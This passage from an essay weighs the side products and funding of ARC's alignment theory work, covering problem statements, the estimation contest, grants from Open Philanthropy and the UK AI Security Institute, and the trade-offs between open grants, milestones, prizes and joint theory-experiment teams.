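The usual reply is that funders can't request a tool nobody has thought of. This applies more to cumulant propagation than to the detectors. A funder could hardly have asked in 2022 for an estimator that beats sampling on wide random networks, since ARC took about three years to settle on that target. But the estimator has no practical use until it works on trained networks. For now it is mainly valuable as a step towards ARC's main goal, which the first term of the formula already counts, so listing it as a side product would count the same benefit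 twice.

Another objection is that a programme judged by its side products will drift away from its goal, because researchers who must show something useful every year may choose easy problems that don't advance it. This doesn't seem to have happened at ARC. After ARC adopted a measurable target in 2025, it produced its best algorithm, and its main plan became more ambitious. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, the researcher who was apparently Christiano described ARC's new answers as bolder and more falsifiable, which he thought would help it succeed or fail faster. ARC probably avoided drift because its target was a step towards the main goal, whereas a yearly quota of detectors for AI companies might well have caused it.

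Problem statements have been ARC's most widely used product. Other groups took up its detection problem and reused its test setting for rare outputs, and funders have adopted the rare-output problem. Coefficient Giving quoted Wu and Hilton's definition in its 2025 call, invited new methods for their benchmarks, and described the topic as one of its favourites for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same definition in *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda, and also invites new methods for the benchmarks.

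These endorsements are not entirely independent. Coefficient Giving had funded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) before adopting the problem, and ARC thanks Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, for comments on one of its posts. Somebody else might have posed the problem for language models within a few years anyway, since it already existed in computer vision.

Funders also adopted ARC's problem more readily than researchers adopted its preferred solution. ARC had hoped to extrapolate from activations, and Coefficient Giving was more excited about that than about better importance sampling. But most methods published since rely on sampling, including the one by Angell and colleagues, whose project received an AISI grant.

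Writing a problem statement takes little money, but it can lead other groups to spend a lot working on the problem. Mechanistic anomaly detection, for example, still has no precise mathematical form. If the problem turns out to be badly posed, EleutherAI and other groups outside ARC will have borne most of the cost, which will not appear in ARC's budget.

Defenders of foundational work also count negative results as useful, and one of ARC's helped set the standard of evidence for other people's grants. In its call, Coefficient Giving required projects that look inside a model to compare their methods with the strongest ones that don't, citing Wu and Hilton's finding that importance sampling beat ARC's activation extrapolation. The requirement is a good one, though that finding has since become less certain.

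It is harder to assign credit for the theorems on backdoors. Probably nobody else was about to prove them, so u is fairly high. But the theorems have mainly influenced other theory, not the people who build detectors, so w is small so far.

The last common reply is that a programme trains people. Matolcsi went on to the European AI Office, where understanding alignment research is presumably useful, although he might have learned it elsewhere. The most prominent group to come out of ARC is METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do. It began as a separate team inside ARC, and Matolcsi stresses that the two teams shared an organisation only for convenience. METR is therefore not a side product of the theory, although it is a good reason to be glad that somebody funded ARC in 2022.

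### The money on record

The known grants to ARC are small. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 in March 2022 and, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022), a further $1.25 million over two years that November. Both were for general support, so ARC was free to choose what to work on. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to ARC, *Alignment Research Center*, contains only these two, which total $1,515,000. This total doesn't measure the cost of the theory programme, because ARC may have had other donors and some of the money may have gone to the team that became METR.

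The main team that tested ARC's detection problem had more funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose's interpretability research at EleutherAI, including the cost of hiring other researchers. This was about 74% more than ARC's two grants together, though it also paid for research unrelated to anomaly detection. Johnston and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy grant, presumably this one, funded Johnston and Belrose.

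For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 at around $12 million. The next year, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The money was for many kinds of research, most of them experimental. Open Philanthropy thought it more sensible, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's language models by experiment than by mathematics. It wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as those that would require searching every possible input.

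Public money for alignment theory arrived at about the same time. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, when the first grants were announced. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. If the whole sum went to those projects, the average grant was about £450,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

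The $150,000 in prizes for ARC's estimation contest came to about a tenth as much as the two recorded grants to ARC.

### Four ways to buy side products

An open grant suits work whose useful results nobody can yet describe. In 2022, the obvious milestones for ARC would have been the six properties it wanted an estimator to have. A contract with those milestones would have paid ARC to continue the part of its research that Hilton later thought had received too much attention. With general support, ARC could change its target. But an open grant gives a researcher no particular reason to stop, and a theory can remain promising for a long time.

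Milestones work better once there is a good measure of progress. UK AISI requires grant holders to report against financial and other performance metrics and to attend regular progress meetings. Applicants to the Alignment Project also worked with AISI staff on their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to the intended benefit. It is fair to ask for this account when a programme plans to build a tool, but a programme can't give one for a side product it hasn't thought of.

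ARC now has research goals that could serve as milestones. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models, a collection of tiny networks, would be a huge milestone. A funder could tie a payment to that goal without telling ARC how to reach it.

Prizes can reach people a grant-maker would never have found. The one-person team 504aldo made ARC's third-order algorithm efficient enough to use in the contest, and ARC paid nothing in advance for the work. But a prize needs a target that entrants can't easily game. ARC avoided trained networks partly because entrants could have used a lot of computation beforehand to fit predictors to them. The contest therefore produced better methods for random networks, although the ultimate aim is to analyse trained ones.

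Most of the knowledge a contest produces also stays with the entrants, and in this case few of them published write-ups. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize to the next eligible team. This rule makes the winning methods public but not the failed ones, and knowing what failed can save other researchers just as much time. The $150,000 also understates the cost of what the contest produced, because ARC had first spent years finding a problem worth setting.

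The remaining option is to pay theorists and experimenters to work together. Vaintrob wanted more of this exchange, and the Alignment Project offers a version of it by giving grant holders computing resources and an AISI researcher to discuss ideas with. Open Philanthropy had funded theory at ARC and experiments at EleutherAI on the same problem, but the work was done in separate organisations, and ARC had no detector of its own for EleutherAI to test. Wu and Hilton's study combined theory and experiment better. It compared a derived method with an established competitor on a common test, so a single paper could show that the derived method performed worse.

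For a funder who mainly wants side products, the order of these payments probably matters more than the choice between them. A small open grant makes sense while researchers are looking for a measurable problem. Once they have one, prizes and experimental teams are likely to produce tools faster than more theory would. ARC has found such a problem for random networks but not for trained ones. It also expects to grow rapidly, so its next few years will probably cost much more than the grants of 2022. That gives a funder more reason to make part of the money depend on a result with trained networks.
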